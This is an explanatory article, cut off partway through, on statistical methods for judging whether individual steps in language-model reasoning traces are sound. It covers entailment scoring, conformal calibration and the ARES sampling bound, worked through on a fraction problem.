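# Statistical guarantees for the soundness of individual steps in language-model reasoning

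## What makes a reasoning step sound, and what can be guaranteed about it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually solve a hard problem by writing out intermediate steps before they give an answer. Each step is usually a sentence or a single claim, and the full sequence of steps for one problem is called a reasoning trace. Later steps build on earlier ones, so an early mistake can make the rest of the trace wrong.

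A program can check every line of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Most reasoning traces are ordinary prose with some equations, and no such checker exists for prose. Researchers have therefore developed statistical methods that score each step, or keep only some steps, and bound some kind of error in the result. The methods differ in what they count as a wrong step and in what the bound applies to.

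A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so checking the final answer does not show that the steps are sound. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cite a benchmark on which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% for olympiad-level mathematics problems. Bad steps matter most when people or programs use the steps themselves. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the examples of debugging, teaching and software agents, where one bad intermediate step can do damage even if the answer is correct.

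### A fraction problem, solved twice

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a school algebra problem to show how steps go wrong. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than three times its numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator. The two facts given in the problem are base claims, which serve as premises. Everything the model adds is a derived claim, and these are the claims that need checking.

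To solve it, call the numerator $x$, so that the denominator is $3x-7$. Cross-multiplying $x/(3x-7)=2/5$ gives $5x=2(3x-7)=6x-14$, and so $x=14$. The denominator is then 35, and 14/35 is indeed 2/5. A post by the same researchers on the blog DebugML prints this solution next to a faulty one:

| Step | Correct trace | Faulty trace | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let the numerator be $x$ | Let the numerator be $x$ | none |
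| 2 | The denominator is $3x-7$ | The denominator is $3x-7$ | none |
| 3 | $x/(3x-7)=2/5$ | $x/(3x-7)=3/5$ | ungrounded |
| 4 | $5x=6x-14$ | $5x=9x-20$ | invalid |
| 5 | $x=14$ | $x=5$ | propagated error |

Step 3 of the faulty trace is ungrounded, meaning that it disagrees with the information in the problem, because the model copied 2/5 as 3/5. Step 4 is invalid, meaning that it does not follow from the earlier steps. Even with the miscopied fraction, the right-hand side should be $3(3x-7)=9x-21$, but the model wrote $9x-20$. Step 5 is a propagated error. It contains no new mistake, since $5x=9x-20$ implies $4x=20$ and $x=5$, but its conclusion is wrong because of the earlier errors (a numerator of 5 would make the fraction 5/8).

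A sound step agrees with the given information, follows validly, and does not rest on an earlier error. One error can change how another step is classified. If the model had multiplied correctly and written $9x-21$, step 4 would have been a propagated error, and the final answer would have been 5.25.

Lee and Hockenmaier list two more qualities of a step, coherence and utility. A step is incoherent if it relies on something the trace never introduced, for example by adding 42 to 16 when no earlier step explains the 42. A step lacks utility if it makes no progress toward the answer. Soundness covers neither quality, so every step in a trace can be sound even if some are incoherent or lack utility.

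### Entailment and hard soundness

Most of these methods check whether a step follows by using some notion of entailment. Premises entail a claim if the claim must be true whenever the premises are. Everyday language is rarely that strict, so You et al. use an entailment model, which takes premises and a claim and returns a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the premises support the claim. In their example, Sarah puts on running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk while the sun is setting. The claim that she is going for an evening run might score 0.85.

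A claim can be true even if the premises do not entail it. The facts about the shoes and the sunset neither support nor rule out the claim that Sarah lives in Philadelphia. In the fraction problem, $x=5$ contradicts the base claims, whereas a remark about the boiling point of water would be unsupported but could be true. A checker built on entailment gives both a low score. A step can also be sound but false if the problem misstates a fact, because You et al. take the base claims as given and leave their accuracy to an outside check.

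The strictest standard they define is hard soundness. Write the base claims as $C_1,\dots,C_n$, the derived claims as $C_{n+1},\dots,C_{n+m}$, and the entailment model as $\mathcal{E}$. A trace is hard-sound if

$$\mathcal{E}\big((C_1,\dots,C_{n+k-1}),\,C_{n+k}\big)=1 \quad\text{for every } k=1,\dots,m.$$

Each derived claim must follow with certainty from everything before it. If the entailment model makes no mistakes, every claim in a trace that passes is a consequence of the base claims. Step 1 follows from the base claims. Step 2 follows from the base claims and step 1, and therefore from the base claims alone. The same reasoning applies to each later step. The faulty fraction trace fails at step 3.

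However, hard soundness can pass a step that relies on an earlier error. The premises for step 5 include the wrong equation from step 4, and $x=5$ does follow from that equation, so the last step passes even though the trace as a whole fails. In strict logic the problem is worse, because the premises now put the fraction at both 2/5 and 3/5, and contradictory premises entail any claim. ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), proposed by You and colleagues, addresses this by giving each step a graded score, averaged over which earlier claims are kept as premises.

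### Why yes-or-no labels are brittle

Most readers would accept the inference about Sarah's run, but a trace that included it could not be hard-sound, because 0.85 is less than 1. Outside mathematics and formal logic, requiring certainty would rule out much reasoning that nobody objects to.

Giving a whole trace a single verdict also discards the correct steps in faulty traces. Steps 1 and 2 of the faulty fraction trace are correct, and anyone repairing the solution would want to keep them. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, plotted where the first labelled error falls in the faulty traces of six datasets, and it often comes after several correct steps. The problem is worse for long traces, which are more likely to contain an error. If every step of a 50-step trace had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 40% of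 such traces would contain an error, even though 99% of all steps would be right.

Turning a score into a yes or a no also requires a cut-off, and tiny differences decide the outcome for scores near it. With a cut-off of 0.8, a step at 0.79 fails and a step at 0.81 passes, though a slight rewording of the premises might well have swapped them. Steps at 0.81 and 0.99 get the same label. Graded scores preserve that difference, but the user must still choose which steps to act on, and a cut-off picked by feel has no known error rate.

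### How models score steps now

Two kinds of verifier are common. (A verifier is any model or procedure that scores or judges steps or traces.) One is the process reward model, a language model with an extra output layer that researchers train to score each step. In the version that Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, treat as the basic one, the score of step $t$ is

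$$r_t=\sigma\big(f_\theta(q,s_{1:t})\big),$$

where $q$ is the problem, $s_{1:t}$ is the trace up to and including step $t$, $f_\theta$ is the raw output of the network, and $\sigma$ squeezes that output into the range between 0 and 1. Training uses steps that people or automatic procedures have labelled 1 for good or 0 for bad. A common penalty is $-\log r_t$ for a good step and $-\log(1-r_t)$ for a bad one. A score of 0.9 thus costs 0.11 if the step is good and 2.30 if it is bad, and over many examples these penalties pull the scores toward the labels.

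The other kind is a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a judge. Lee and Hockenmaier describe three formats: the judge may rule on the entire trace, find the first faulty step, or assess one step given the problem and the steps before it. Hybrids write a critique first and then give a number.

Both kinds make mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that process reward models are learned, so they can be biased or miscalibrated. In a miscalibrated model, for example, only 70% of the steps scored 0.9 might be good. Judges have particular trouble with propagated errors. As DebugML explains, a judge reading the faulty fraction trace may pass step 5 because it follows from step 4. The first step that a checker rejects is also not always where the error began. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes cases in which an early mistake looks plausible and raises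 suspicion only when its consequences appear in later steps.

*Reasoning Jury* (2026), a paper from Amazon, reports that even frontier models do poorly when they judge long traces alone. A panel of open-weight models that deliberated before giving a verdict did significantly better, at 8 to 16% of the cost. The user still has no bound on how often the panel's verdict will be wrong.

### Three kinds of guarantee

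Papers in this area use the word "guarantee" for at least three different things, and it is easy to read one as another.

The most modest of these guarantees concerns the accuracy of an estimate. The ARES score is an average over possible sets of premises, and there can be too many for a computer to run through. Step 5 of the fraction trace has six claims before it (two base claims and four steps), which makes $2^6=64$ possible sets, and every further claim doubles the number. You et al. therefore sample sets of premises at random. They prove that with enough samples the estimates for all steps of a trace lie within a chosen margin of the exact scores, except with some small chosen probability. As in an opinion poll, a larger sample shrinks the margin of error but does not fix a badly worded question. If the entailment model wrongly rates step 4 at 0.95 whatever the premises, the estimate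 will stay at 0.95 however many samples are taken. The guarantee holds for any entailment model, good or bad, so on its own it cannot show that a step is sound.

Conformal methods give a guarantee about future traces. Researchers set aside a calibration set, a collection of labelled examples that played no part in training, and use it to choose the cut-off. The method of Cheung and colleagues keeps the opening steps of a trace and stops before the first step whose risk score exceeds the cut-off. They choose the cut-off so that the part they keep contains a labelled error with probability at most $\alpha$, a level the user sets. With $\alpha=0.05$, this happens for at most one trace in twenty on average. That average includes traces where the method abstains, meaning that it keeps no steps and so cannot keep an error. The guarantee holds even if the verifier that produces the scores is poor,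 but a poor verifier tends to lead to a cut-off that keeps few steps. The guarantee does require future traces to resemble the calibration traces, in a sense made exact below.

A third kind of guarantee concerns how the verifier is trained. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) study how many examples a learning procedure needs to pick a good verifier from a given family of candidates. A "simple" verifier must rarely err on new traces from the same source as its training traces, while a "trustable" verifier must, for most problems, reject every faulty trace, whatever its source. One of their constructions never accepts a faulty trace on any problem, though it rejects some correct ones.

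Their assumptions are correspondingly stronger. The family of candidate verifiers must contain a perfect one. Trustable verifiers also require a reliable source of correct solutions to learn from and a finite set of possible reasoning steps. Conformal methods make none of these assumptions and instead measure how far to rely on whatever verifier is available.

### Exchangeability, and what an error rate averages over

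Conformal methods assume exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines random examples $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ as exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are cards from a shuffled deck, although they are not independent, since an ace on the first draw makes a second ace less likely. Cheung and colleagues treat a whole trace together with its labels as one example, so the steps inside a trace may depend on one another in any way. Exchangeability holds, for instance, if calibration and future traces are independent draws from the same mix of problems, with the same model, prompting and labelling procedure.

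Suppose 99 calibration examples and one new example are ranked by how strict a cut-off each would need to avoid an error. If the 100 examples are exchangeable, and ignoring ties, the new one is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking. It therefore has a 10% chance of being among the ten that need the strictest cut-offs, so a cut-off strict enough for the other ninety fails on the new example at most 10% of the time.

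That 10% is a marginal guarantee, meaning that it bounds the error rate averaged over calibration sets and future examples. A team that calibrates only once may get a rule that does better or worse than this average. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the distribution of the rule's success rate for independent examples without ties. With 99 calibration examples and a 10% target, that distribution is Beta(90, 10). The error rate then averages 10% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and about 46% of calibration sets produce a rule whose true error rate is above 10%. More calibration data narrows the spread. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) reports that with 1,000 examples the success rate is typically between 88 and 92%.

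Teams that find a 46% chance of missing their target too high can use a high-probability guarantee, which bounds the error rate of the specific rule they obtain in all but a fraction $\delta$ of calibration draws. In the example with 99 calibration examples, a team can get an error rate of at most 10% in at least nine draws out of ten by running the same procedure with a target of 6% instead of 10%. This makes the cut-off stricter and so increases abstention. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a bound of this form to decide when a model can stop reasoning early. For this guarantee, Angelopoulos and colleagues require independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability, because otherwise even a large calibration set may not reflect future examples.

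Neither guarantee applies to an individual trace. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, and a method that is always right about A and always wrong about B. The method still meets a 90% success guarantee. Similarly, a rule for certifying traces could meet a 10% error target on a mixture of algebra and geometry problems while failing on every geometry problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, when inputs vary continuously, any method that controls the error rate for each input separately without further assumptions gives uninformative results. A guarantee for each of a few groups is possible, but algebra and geometry would each need a separate cut-off and enough labelled traces.

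## How can a step be scored when earlier steps may be wrong?

A checker has to decide which earlier claims to use as premises for a step. If it uses all of them, step 5 of the faulty fraction trace passes because it follows from the bad equation in step 4. If it uses only the base claims, it excludes the bad equation but has to get from the word problem to the answer in one inference. On a long trace, a correct last step may then look as unsupported as a wrong one. DebugML also describes two older evaluation tools, ROSCOE and ReCEval, which compare a step with earlier claims one at a time. They can still compare it with a wrong claim, and they miss errors that appear only when several claims are combined.

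You et al. want a checker to be robust, so that earlier errors do not distort its judgment of the current step; causal, so that later steps do not influence that judgment; and sufficient, so that the premises include every relevant claim. Using all earlier claims as premises is not robust, and using only the base claims is not sufficient. A judge that reads the whole trace at once sees every relevant claim, but it also sees the earlier errors and the later steps.

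ARES is an attempt to meet all three. The paper cites psychological research in which people who doubt a statement tend to leave it out of their later reasoning. Similarly, ARES randomly samples which earlier steps to keep as premises, keeping each with probability equal to that step's own score. It then scores the current step by its average entailment across the sampled premise sets.

### From entailment to a score

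The entailment model is an ordinary language model prompted to judge whether some premises support a claim. You et al. used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with about 4 billion parameters. The model either answers yes or no, which counts as 1 or 0, or picks one of seven labels from "Very Unlikely" to "Very Likely", each assigned a number between 0 and 1. ARES uses only this number, so it can use any model that produces one.

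Each base claim $C_i$ comes with a prior probability $p_i$ of being sound, which the user supplies. A string of zeros and ones, $\alpha$, records which claims are in a premise set: $\alpha_i=1$ if $C_i$ is in and $\alpha_i=0$ if it is out. ARES draws the base claims independently, so a particular selection of them has probability

$$\Pr[\alpha_{1:n}]=\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^{1-\alpha_i}\,p_i^{\alpha_i}.$$

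The exponents work as switches. A claim that is in contributes the factor $p_i$, and a claim that is out contributes $1-p_i$.

Derived claims join the premises one at a time. Let $C(\alpha)$ be the claims that $\alpha$ keeps, and let $e_k(\alpha)=\mathcal{E}(C(\alpha),C_{n+k})$ be the entailment of the $k$-th derived claim from them. ARES keeps that claim with probability $e_k$ and drops it with probability $1-e_k$:

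$$\Pr[\alpha_{1:n+k}]=\Pr[\alpha_{1:n+k-1}]\cdot e_k^{\,\alpha_{n+k}}(1-e_k)^{1-\alpha_{n+k}}.$$

The entailment stability score of step $k$ is its entailment averaged over all possible sets of earlier claims, with each set weighted by its probability:

$$\tau_k=\sum_{\alpha\in\{0,1\}^{n+k-1}}e_k(\alpha)\,\Pr[\alpha].$$

This is also the overall probability that ARES keeps step $k$ as a premise for later steps.

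Both probability formulas given here correct errors in the published versions. In the conference version, You and colleagues give $(1-p_i)$ the exponent $\alpha_i$ instead of $1-\alpha_i$. A base claim with $p_i=0.95$ would then have weight 0.0475 for being included and weight 1 for being excluded, so the formula would almost always exclude a trusted claim, and the weights would not add up to 1. Their recursion for derived claims multiplies by $e_k$ alone, which is correct only when the claim is included. DebugML prints the first formula correctly but omits the factor $1-e_k$ from the second. The errors are only in the notation, since the sampling algorithm draws premise sets with the correct probabilities.

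### A worked example

Suppose the base claims are certain and the entailment model rates step 1 at only 0.2. Step 2 depends heavily on step 1: its entailment is 0.95 if step 1 is among the premises and 0.1 if it is not. ARES keeps step 1 a fifth of the time, so

$$\tau_2=0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.1=0.27.$$

A checker that trusts all earlier steps would give step 2 a score of 0.95. If step 1 instead has entailment 0.9, the score of step 2 falls to $0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.1=0.865$. It falls only because step 1 has less support, since the inference from step 1 to step 2 is equally strong in both cases.

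(The printed recursion, taken literally, would give both branches a weight of 0.2 in the first case and a score of 0.21. DebugML's version would give 0.29.)

A doubtful early step does not lower the scores of later steps that do not depend on it. If step 2 had entailment 0.95 with or without step 1, its score would be 0.95 however doubtful step 1 was. This lets ARES distinguish mistakes that affect later steps from those that don't.

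ARES's recursion accounts for the dependence between earlier steps, which multiplying their scores would ignore. Suppose step 1 scores 0.2 and step 2 scores 0.27, with entailment 0.95 when step 1 is among its premises. Suppose also that step 3 has entailment 0.95 if steps 1 and 2 are both among the premises and 0.1 otherwise. ARES keeps both earlier steps with probability $0.2\times0.95=0.19$, so step 3 scores $0.19\times0.95+0.81\times0.1\approx0.26$. Multiplying the scores of steps 1 and 2 would put the probability of keeping both at $0.2\times0.27=0.054$, which is far too low because ARES keeps step 2 mostly when it has kept step 1.

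In the faulty fraction trace, suppose every $p_i$ is 1 and an ideal entailment model returns 1 for a step that follows from its premises and 0 for one that does not. Steps 1 and 2 score 1, so ARES keeps them as premises. Step 3 contradicts the given fraction, so it scores 0 and ARES drops it. ARES then checks step 4 against the base claims and the first two steps. These give $5x=6x-14$, not $5x=9x-20$, so step 4 scores 0. The same premises lead to $x=14$, so step 5 also scores 0, and ARES catches the propagated error.

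When entailments are less certain, scores can fall along a trace even if no step contains a mistake. Suppose the entailment model gives each step 0.95 if ARES kept the previous step and 0 otherwise. The score of step $k$ is then $0.95^k$, which is about 0.60 at step 10 and 0.08 at step 50. This decline is correct if one in twenty such inferences fails. But if the model gives 0.95 to inferences that are certain, the later steps of a long, sound trace get very low scores.

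### The sampling algorithm

Computing the exact score requires summing over $2^{n+k-1}$ premise sets, so You and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their algorithm takes the trace, the priors $p_1,\dots,p_n$, an entailment model, a margin of error $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. It runs as follows.

1. Set the number of runs to $N=\ln(2m/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$, rounded up, where $m$ is the number of derived claims.
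2. At the start of run $i$, include each base claim $C_j$ with probability $p_j$.
3. Give the entailment model the premises kept so far in this run, together with the next derived claim, and record the number it returns as $p^{(i)}_{n+k}$.
4. Add the claim to this run's premises with probability $p^{(i)}_{n+k}$, and otherwise leave it out.
5. Repeat lines 3 and 4 for every derived claim, in order.
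6. After all $N$ runs, average the recorded numbers for each step: $\hat\tau_k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p^{(i)}_{n+k}$.

You et al. illustrate one run in which the premises for claim 5 are claims 1, 3 and 4. The entailment model gives claim 5 a score of 0.279, which counts toward its average even though the random draw then leaves claim 5 out of the premises for later claims. In the two-step example, about two runs in ten would keep step 1 and record 0.95 for step 2. The other eight would drop step 1 and record 0.1, so the average for step 2 would be near 0.27.

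Line 6 averages the recorded numbers rather than the outcomes of the draws. Both averages converge to $\tau_k$, but the recorded numbers vary less. For step 2 in the example, their standard deviation is 0.34, compared with 0.44 for the draws.

Almost all the computation is in line 3, which queries a language model. Many runs reach the same premises for the same claim, so the program can reuse the earlier answer. Step 2 of the example has only two possible premise sets, so two queries are enough for any number of runs. On their datasets, You et al. needed between 3% and 31% of the queries that the formula for $N$ implies. If every entailment is exactly 0 or 1 and the base claims are always included, all runs are identical and one is enough.

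Reusing answers slightly complicates the estimate, because a language model can answer the same question differently when asked again. The program keeps the first answer to each question, so it estimates the score under those fixed answers, which may differ from the average score over all the answers the model might have given.

### How many runs are enough

The guarantee for ARES is a theorem about the estimates $\hat\tau_k$. If

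$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of the $m$ estimates lies within $\varepsilon$ of the exact score $\tau_k$. This holds for any entailment model and any trace.

The proof is short. For one step $k$, each run records a number between 0 and 1. The runs are independent of one another, and the algorithm draws premise sets with exactly the probabilities in the definition, so the expected value of each recorded number is $\tau_k$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far the average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value, gives

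$$\Pr\big(|\hat\tau_k-\tau_k|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The theorem concerns all $m$ steps at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The chance that any estimate misses by $\varepsilon$ or more is therefore at most $2me^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. Requiring this bound to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $N$ gives the formula. The steps within a run depend on one another, since the draw for step 1 affects the premises for step 2, but the union bound does not require independence.

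For a trace with ten derived claims and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, the formula gives $\ln(200)/0.02\approx264.9$, so 265 runs. A tighter margin is much more expensive:

| Derived claims $m$ | Margin $\varepsilon$ | Failure probability $\delta$ | Runs $N$ | Queries per trace without reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 265 | 2,650 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 381 | 3,810 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 346 | 17,300 |
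| 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1,060 | 10,600 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 26,492 | 264,920 |

A longer trace or a smaller failure probability requires few extra runs, because $m$ and $\delta$ appear inside a logarithm. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many runs. The number of runs does not depend on the number of base claims, even though each extra base claim doubles the number of premise sets. Similarly, the precision of an opinion poll with a random sample depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country.

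DebugML gives a smaller figure, $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$, which is 150 runs at the same settings, but it applies to a single claim. For ten claims at once, 150 runs give a union bound of 0.996 on the probability that at least one estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$, which is almost no guarantee.

Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, so the actual error is usually well inside the margin. For step 2 of the example, 265 runs give an estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.02, although the guaranteed margin is 0.1. This may partly explain why ARES found errors about as well on two of the four datasets when You and colleagues loosened $\varepsilon$ to 0.4, which takes only 17 runs.

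### Where the idea came from

The sampling method comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers on explaining classifiers' predictions. A feature attribution scores the parts of an input by how much they mattered to a prediction. For a photograph, it might pick out a few patches of the image. Such an explanation is hard to rely on if adding a few more patches changes the prediction. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the selected patches are enough for a classifier to classify the image as a loggerhead sea turtle, but adding three more changes the prediction to "coral reef".

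The strictest standard, hard stability, requires that the prediction stay the same whenever up to $r$ features are added. There are usually too many possible additions to check them all. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) avoids this exhaustive check by using a smoothed classifier, which averages the original classifier's predictions over many randomly masked copies of the input. The paper reports only a small loss of accuracy, but Jin and colleagues object that the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier instead of the original, that heavier smoothing reduces accuracy, and that the certified radius is often too conservative.

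Their alternative, soft stability, measures the fraction of possible additions that leave the prediction unchanged. They call this fraction the stability rate and estimate it by trying random additions. Hoeffding's inequality gives the sample size $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$, which DebugML repeats for a single claim. If every sampled addition preserves the prediction, a smaller sample can suffice. For example, 22 successes out of 22 rule out, with 90% confidence, that more than 10% of additions change the prediction.

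ARES applies this to reasoning, replacing image patches with claims and the classifier's prediction with entailment. An early workshop version by You and colleagues was called Reasoning Entailment Stability. ARES changes the mathematics in two ways. It weights premise sets by the entailment model's outputs, whereas Jin and colleagues treat all additions as equally likely. It also estimates $m$ scores together, which is why $m$ appears in its formula.

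The guarantee is also less useful when applied to reasoning. Jin and colleagues want to know how a particular classifier behaves, which they can measure directly by sampling its behaviour. Someone checking a reasoning trace wants to know whether a step follows. The entailment model is only a proxy for that, and the bound still covers only sampling error, not the entailment model's mistakes.

### A perfect certificate from a useless model

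In the extreme case, an entailment model answers "entailed" to everything. Every recorded number is then 1, so the estimated and exact scores under this model are both 1, and the estimation error is zero from the first run. All five steps of the faulty fraction trace would be certified with the top score and no estimation error. A model that always returned 0.5 would satisfy the theorem equally well.

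When You and colleagues inspected Qwen3-4B's outputs, they found that the model frequently classified the next claim as entailed, which they attributed to its limited ability to judge complex reasoning. They acknowledge that ARES can only improve on entailment models that already judge entailment correctly, and that poor calibration can make the scores unreliable.

One wrong entailment score can also distort the scores of later steps. In the worked example, suppose the entailment model gives step 1 a score of 0.95 when the correct score is 0.2. Step 2 then scores $0.95\times0.95+0.05\times0.1\approx0.91$ instead of 0.27. ARES protects later steps from an earlier error only to the extent that the entailment model gives a low score to the step where the error first appears.

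You et al. reply that ARES does not depend on a particular entailment model. Users can substitute a better one, as the team did with a process reward model for mathematics. They also suggest recalibrating the model by temperature scaling, which divides its log-odds by a constant fitted on labelled examples. For instance, a constant of 2 lowers a rating of 0.95 to 0.81.

Swapping the model is the stronger of the two remedies. Temperature scaling can make an overconfident model more cautious, but any inference the model wrongly rated above 0.5 stays above 0.5. Ratings of exactly 0 or 1 do not change, because their log-odds are infinite, and both the yes-or-no format and the seven labels produce such ratings. Labelled examples are needed to tell whether either remedy has helped, since the theorem holds equally well before and after the change.

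### Seven labels as probabilities

With the seven-label format, You and colleagues convert "Very Likely" to 1.0, "Likely" to 0.8, "Somewhat Likely" to 0.6, "Neutral" to 0.5, "Somewhat Unlikely" to 0.4, "Unlikely" to 0.2 and "Very Unlikely" to 0.0. ARES uses these numbers as probabilities for keeping claims, so their exact values affect every later score. If it only ranked steps, the order of the labels would be almost all that mattered. If the model labels five steps in a row "Likely", and each has no support unless ARES keeps the one before, the fifth scores $0.8^5\approx0.33$. It would score 0.17 if "Likely" counted as 0.7.

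The top of the scale matters most because ARES converts "Very Likely" to a probability of 1. If "Very Likely" inferences are actually right 95% of the time, a chain of ten such inferences contains a mistake about 40% of the time, but ARES still gives the tenth step a score of 1.

The middle label has a different problem. In entailment research, "neutral" usually describes a claim that the premises neither support nor contradict, like the claim that Sarah lives in Philadelphia. Such a claim should fail a soundness check, but if the entailment model labels it "Neutral", it scores 0.5 and ARES keeps it as a premise half the time. A careful prompt can steer the model toward a lower label, and You and colleagues report that most of their datasets needed prompts that spelled out what counts as entailed.

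Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions of probability. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, with "very likely" below "almost certain" and "certain". They tended to give higher numbers than people do, except for fixed points such as "impossible" and "even chance".

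The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number that word meant. For GPT-4o-mini, one of the entailment models that You and colleagues used, the two numbers differed by 12.8 points on average. The average difference was 4.5 points for the best model, GPT-5.5, and would be 25 points for a model that always answered 50. These tests used words in isolation, with no premises or claims, so they are only indirect evidence about entailment labels, but they suggest that a score of 0.8 from GPT-4o-mini should not be treated as a measured 80%.

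### Knowledge from outside the premises

ARES relies on entailment falling when a needed premise is missing. Entailment may stay high if the language model scoring it learned the missing fact in training. In the worked example, step 2 had entailment 0.1 without step 1. If the model instead returns 0.9 because its training data included the fact in step 2, the score rises from 0.27 to $0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.9=0.91$ and no longer reflects the weakness of step 1.

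Several studies have found that models confuse whether a statement follows from its premises with whether it is true. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) describes one form of this, attestation bias, in which a model asked whether a premise entails a statement relies too much on its memory of the statement. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In one, the premises are that all things with an engine need oil and that cars need oil, and the conclusion is that cars have engines. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow. Twelve of the 14 models did better when logic and plausibility agreed than when they conflicted. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points, ranging from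 under 2 points for the best models to 46.9 for the worst.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found the same pattern with a larger set of syllogisms and looked for its cause inside the models. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it rejected 98% of invalid arguments with implausible conclusions, but only 67.5% of those with plausible ones. The patterns of internal activity for "valid" and "plausible" were very similar, and adding the "plausible" pattern to the model's activity could change whether it classified an argument as valid.

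A model that accepts a plausible conclusion without the needed premise will do so in run after run, so averaging more runs only gives a more precise estimate of a biased score. Judging improves when the model reasons step by step before answering. Qwen2.5-32B then rejected 86.6% of the invalid but plausible arguments, and the newer Qwen3-14B improved from 90.8% to 99.1%. These results support the advice to switch to a stronger entailment model, but writing out an argument for each of the hundreds or thousands of queries for a trace would take considerable computation.

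A strict ban on outside knowledge would not work either. Step 4 of the correct fraction trace uses cross-multiplication, which is not stated in the problem, but that does not make the step unsound. The entailment model has to use general knowledge such as arithmetic without supplying the particular facts that the trace was supposed to establish. In practice, the wording of the prompt determines what knowledge the model may use, and the theorem holds whatever the prompt allows.

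### Choices that the theorem takes as given

In their main experiments, You and colleagues set the prior on every base claim to 0.95 to allow for the possibility that too many premises would overload the model, rather than to estimate how reliable each claim is. As a result, a sound step that needs three base claims, and has no support without all of them, cannot score above $0.95^3\approx0.86$. If it needs ten, it cannot score above about 0.60. In later tests on synthetic data, a prior of 1 worked consistently better with graded entailments, and it also needs fewer queries. But it treats every statement in the problem as true, including any that are false.

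ARES also needs the trace split into separate claims before it starts. You et al. allow a claim to be anything from a single statement to an entire proof, depending on the subject. Suppose steps 2 and 3 of the faulty fraction trace formed one claim: "The denominator is $3x-7$, so $x/(3x-7)=3/5$." The correct denominator and the miscopied fraction would then share one low score, and ARES would usually drop both. The researchers acknowledge that ARES cannot find errors within a claim and leave finer splitting, which would require more computation, to future work. The theorem applies however the user divides the text, even though different divisions can lead to different verdicts.

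Finally, a score becomes a verdict only when someone chooses a cut-off. You and colleagues mark a step as wrong if its estimate falls below a threshold, which they choose using labelled examples. They try every score that occurs in one fifth of the examples, keep the value that best separates sound from unsound steps, and test it on the rest. (Their measure is macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives sound and unsound steps equal weight.)

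The theorem can help decide whether a step needs more runs. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and the margin is 0.1. If step 2 has an estimate of 0.27, its exact score is at most 0.37 unless the one-in-ten failure has occurred, so more runs are unlikely to change the verdict. If the estimate is 0.45, the exact score could lie on either side of the cut-off, and more runs may be worthwhile. The number of unsound steps on each side of the cut-off depends on the entailment model and the traces. Choosing a cut-off with a bounded error rate requires separate calibration, for example with the conformal methods.

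## Does entailment-based scoring find more errors?

The theorem behind ARES bounds only its sampling error, so only experiments on labelled traces can show whether low scores pick out bad steps. You et al. reported such experiments in a November 2025 conference paper, using GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-4B as entailment models. ARES found far more errors than competing methods in artificial traces where one mistake makes every later step unsound. On solutions to ordinary problems, it did about as well as simpler checkers, and sometimes worse with Qwen3-4B.

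### Four datasets

Two of the datasets come from other groups. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* by having GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions to mathematics problems so that some steps were wrong. Its 6,216 items have 13.4 steps on average. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long traces that models such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote while solving problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The traces have 16 sections on average, and human annotators labelled each section for errors.

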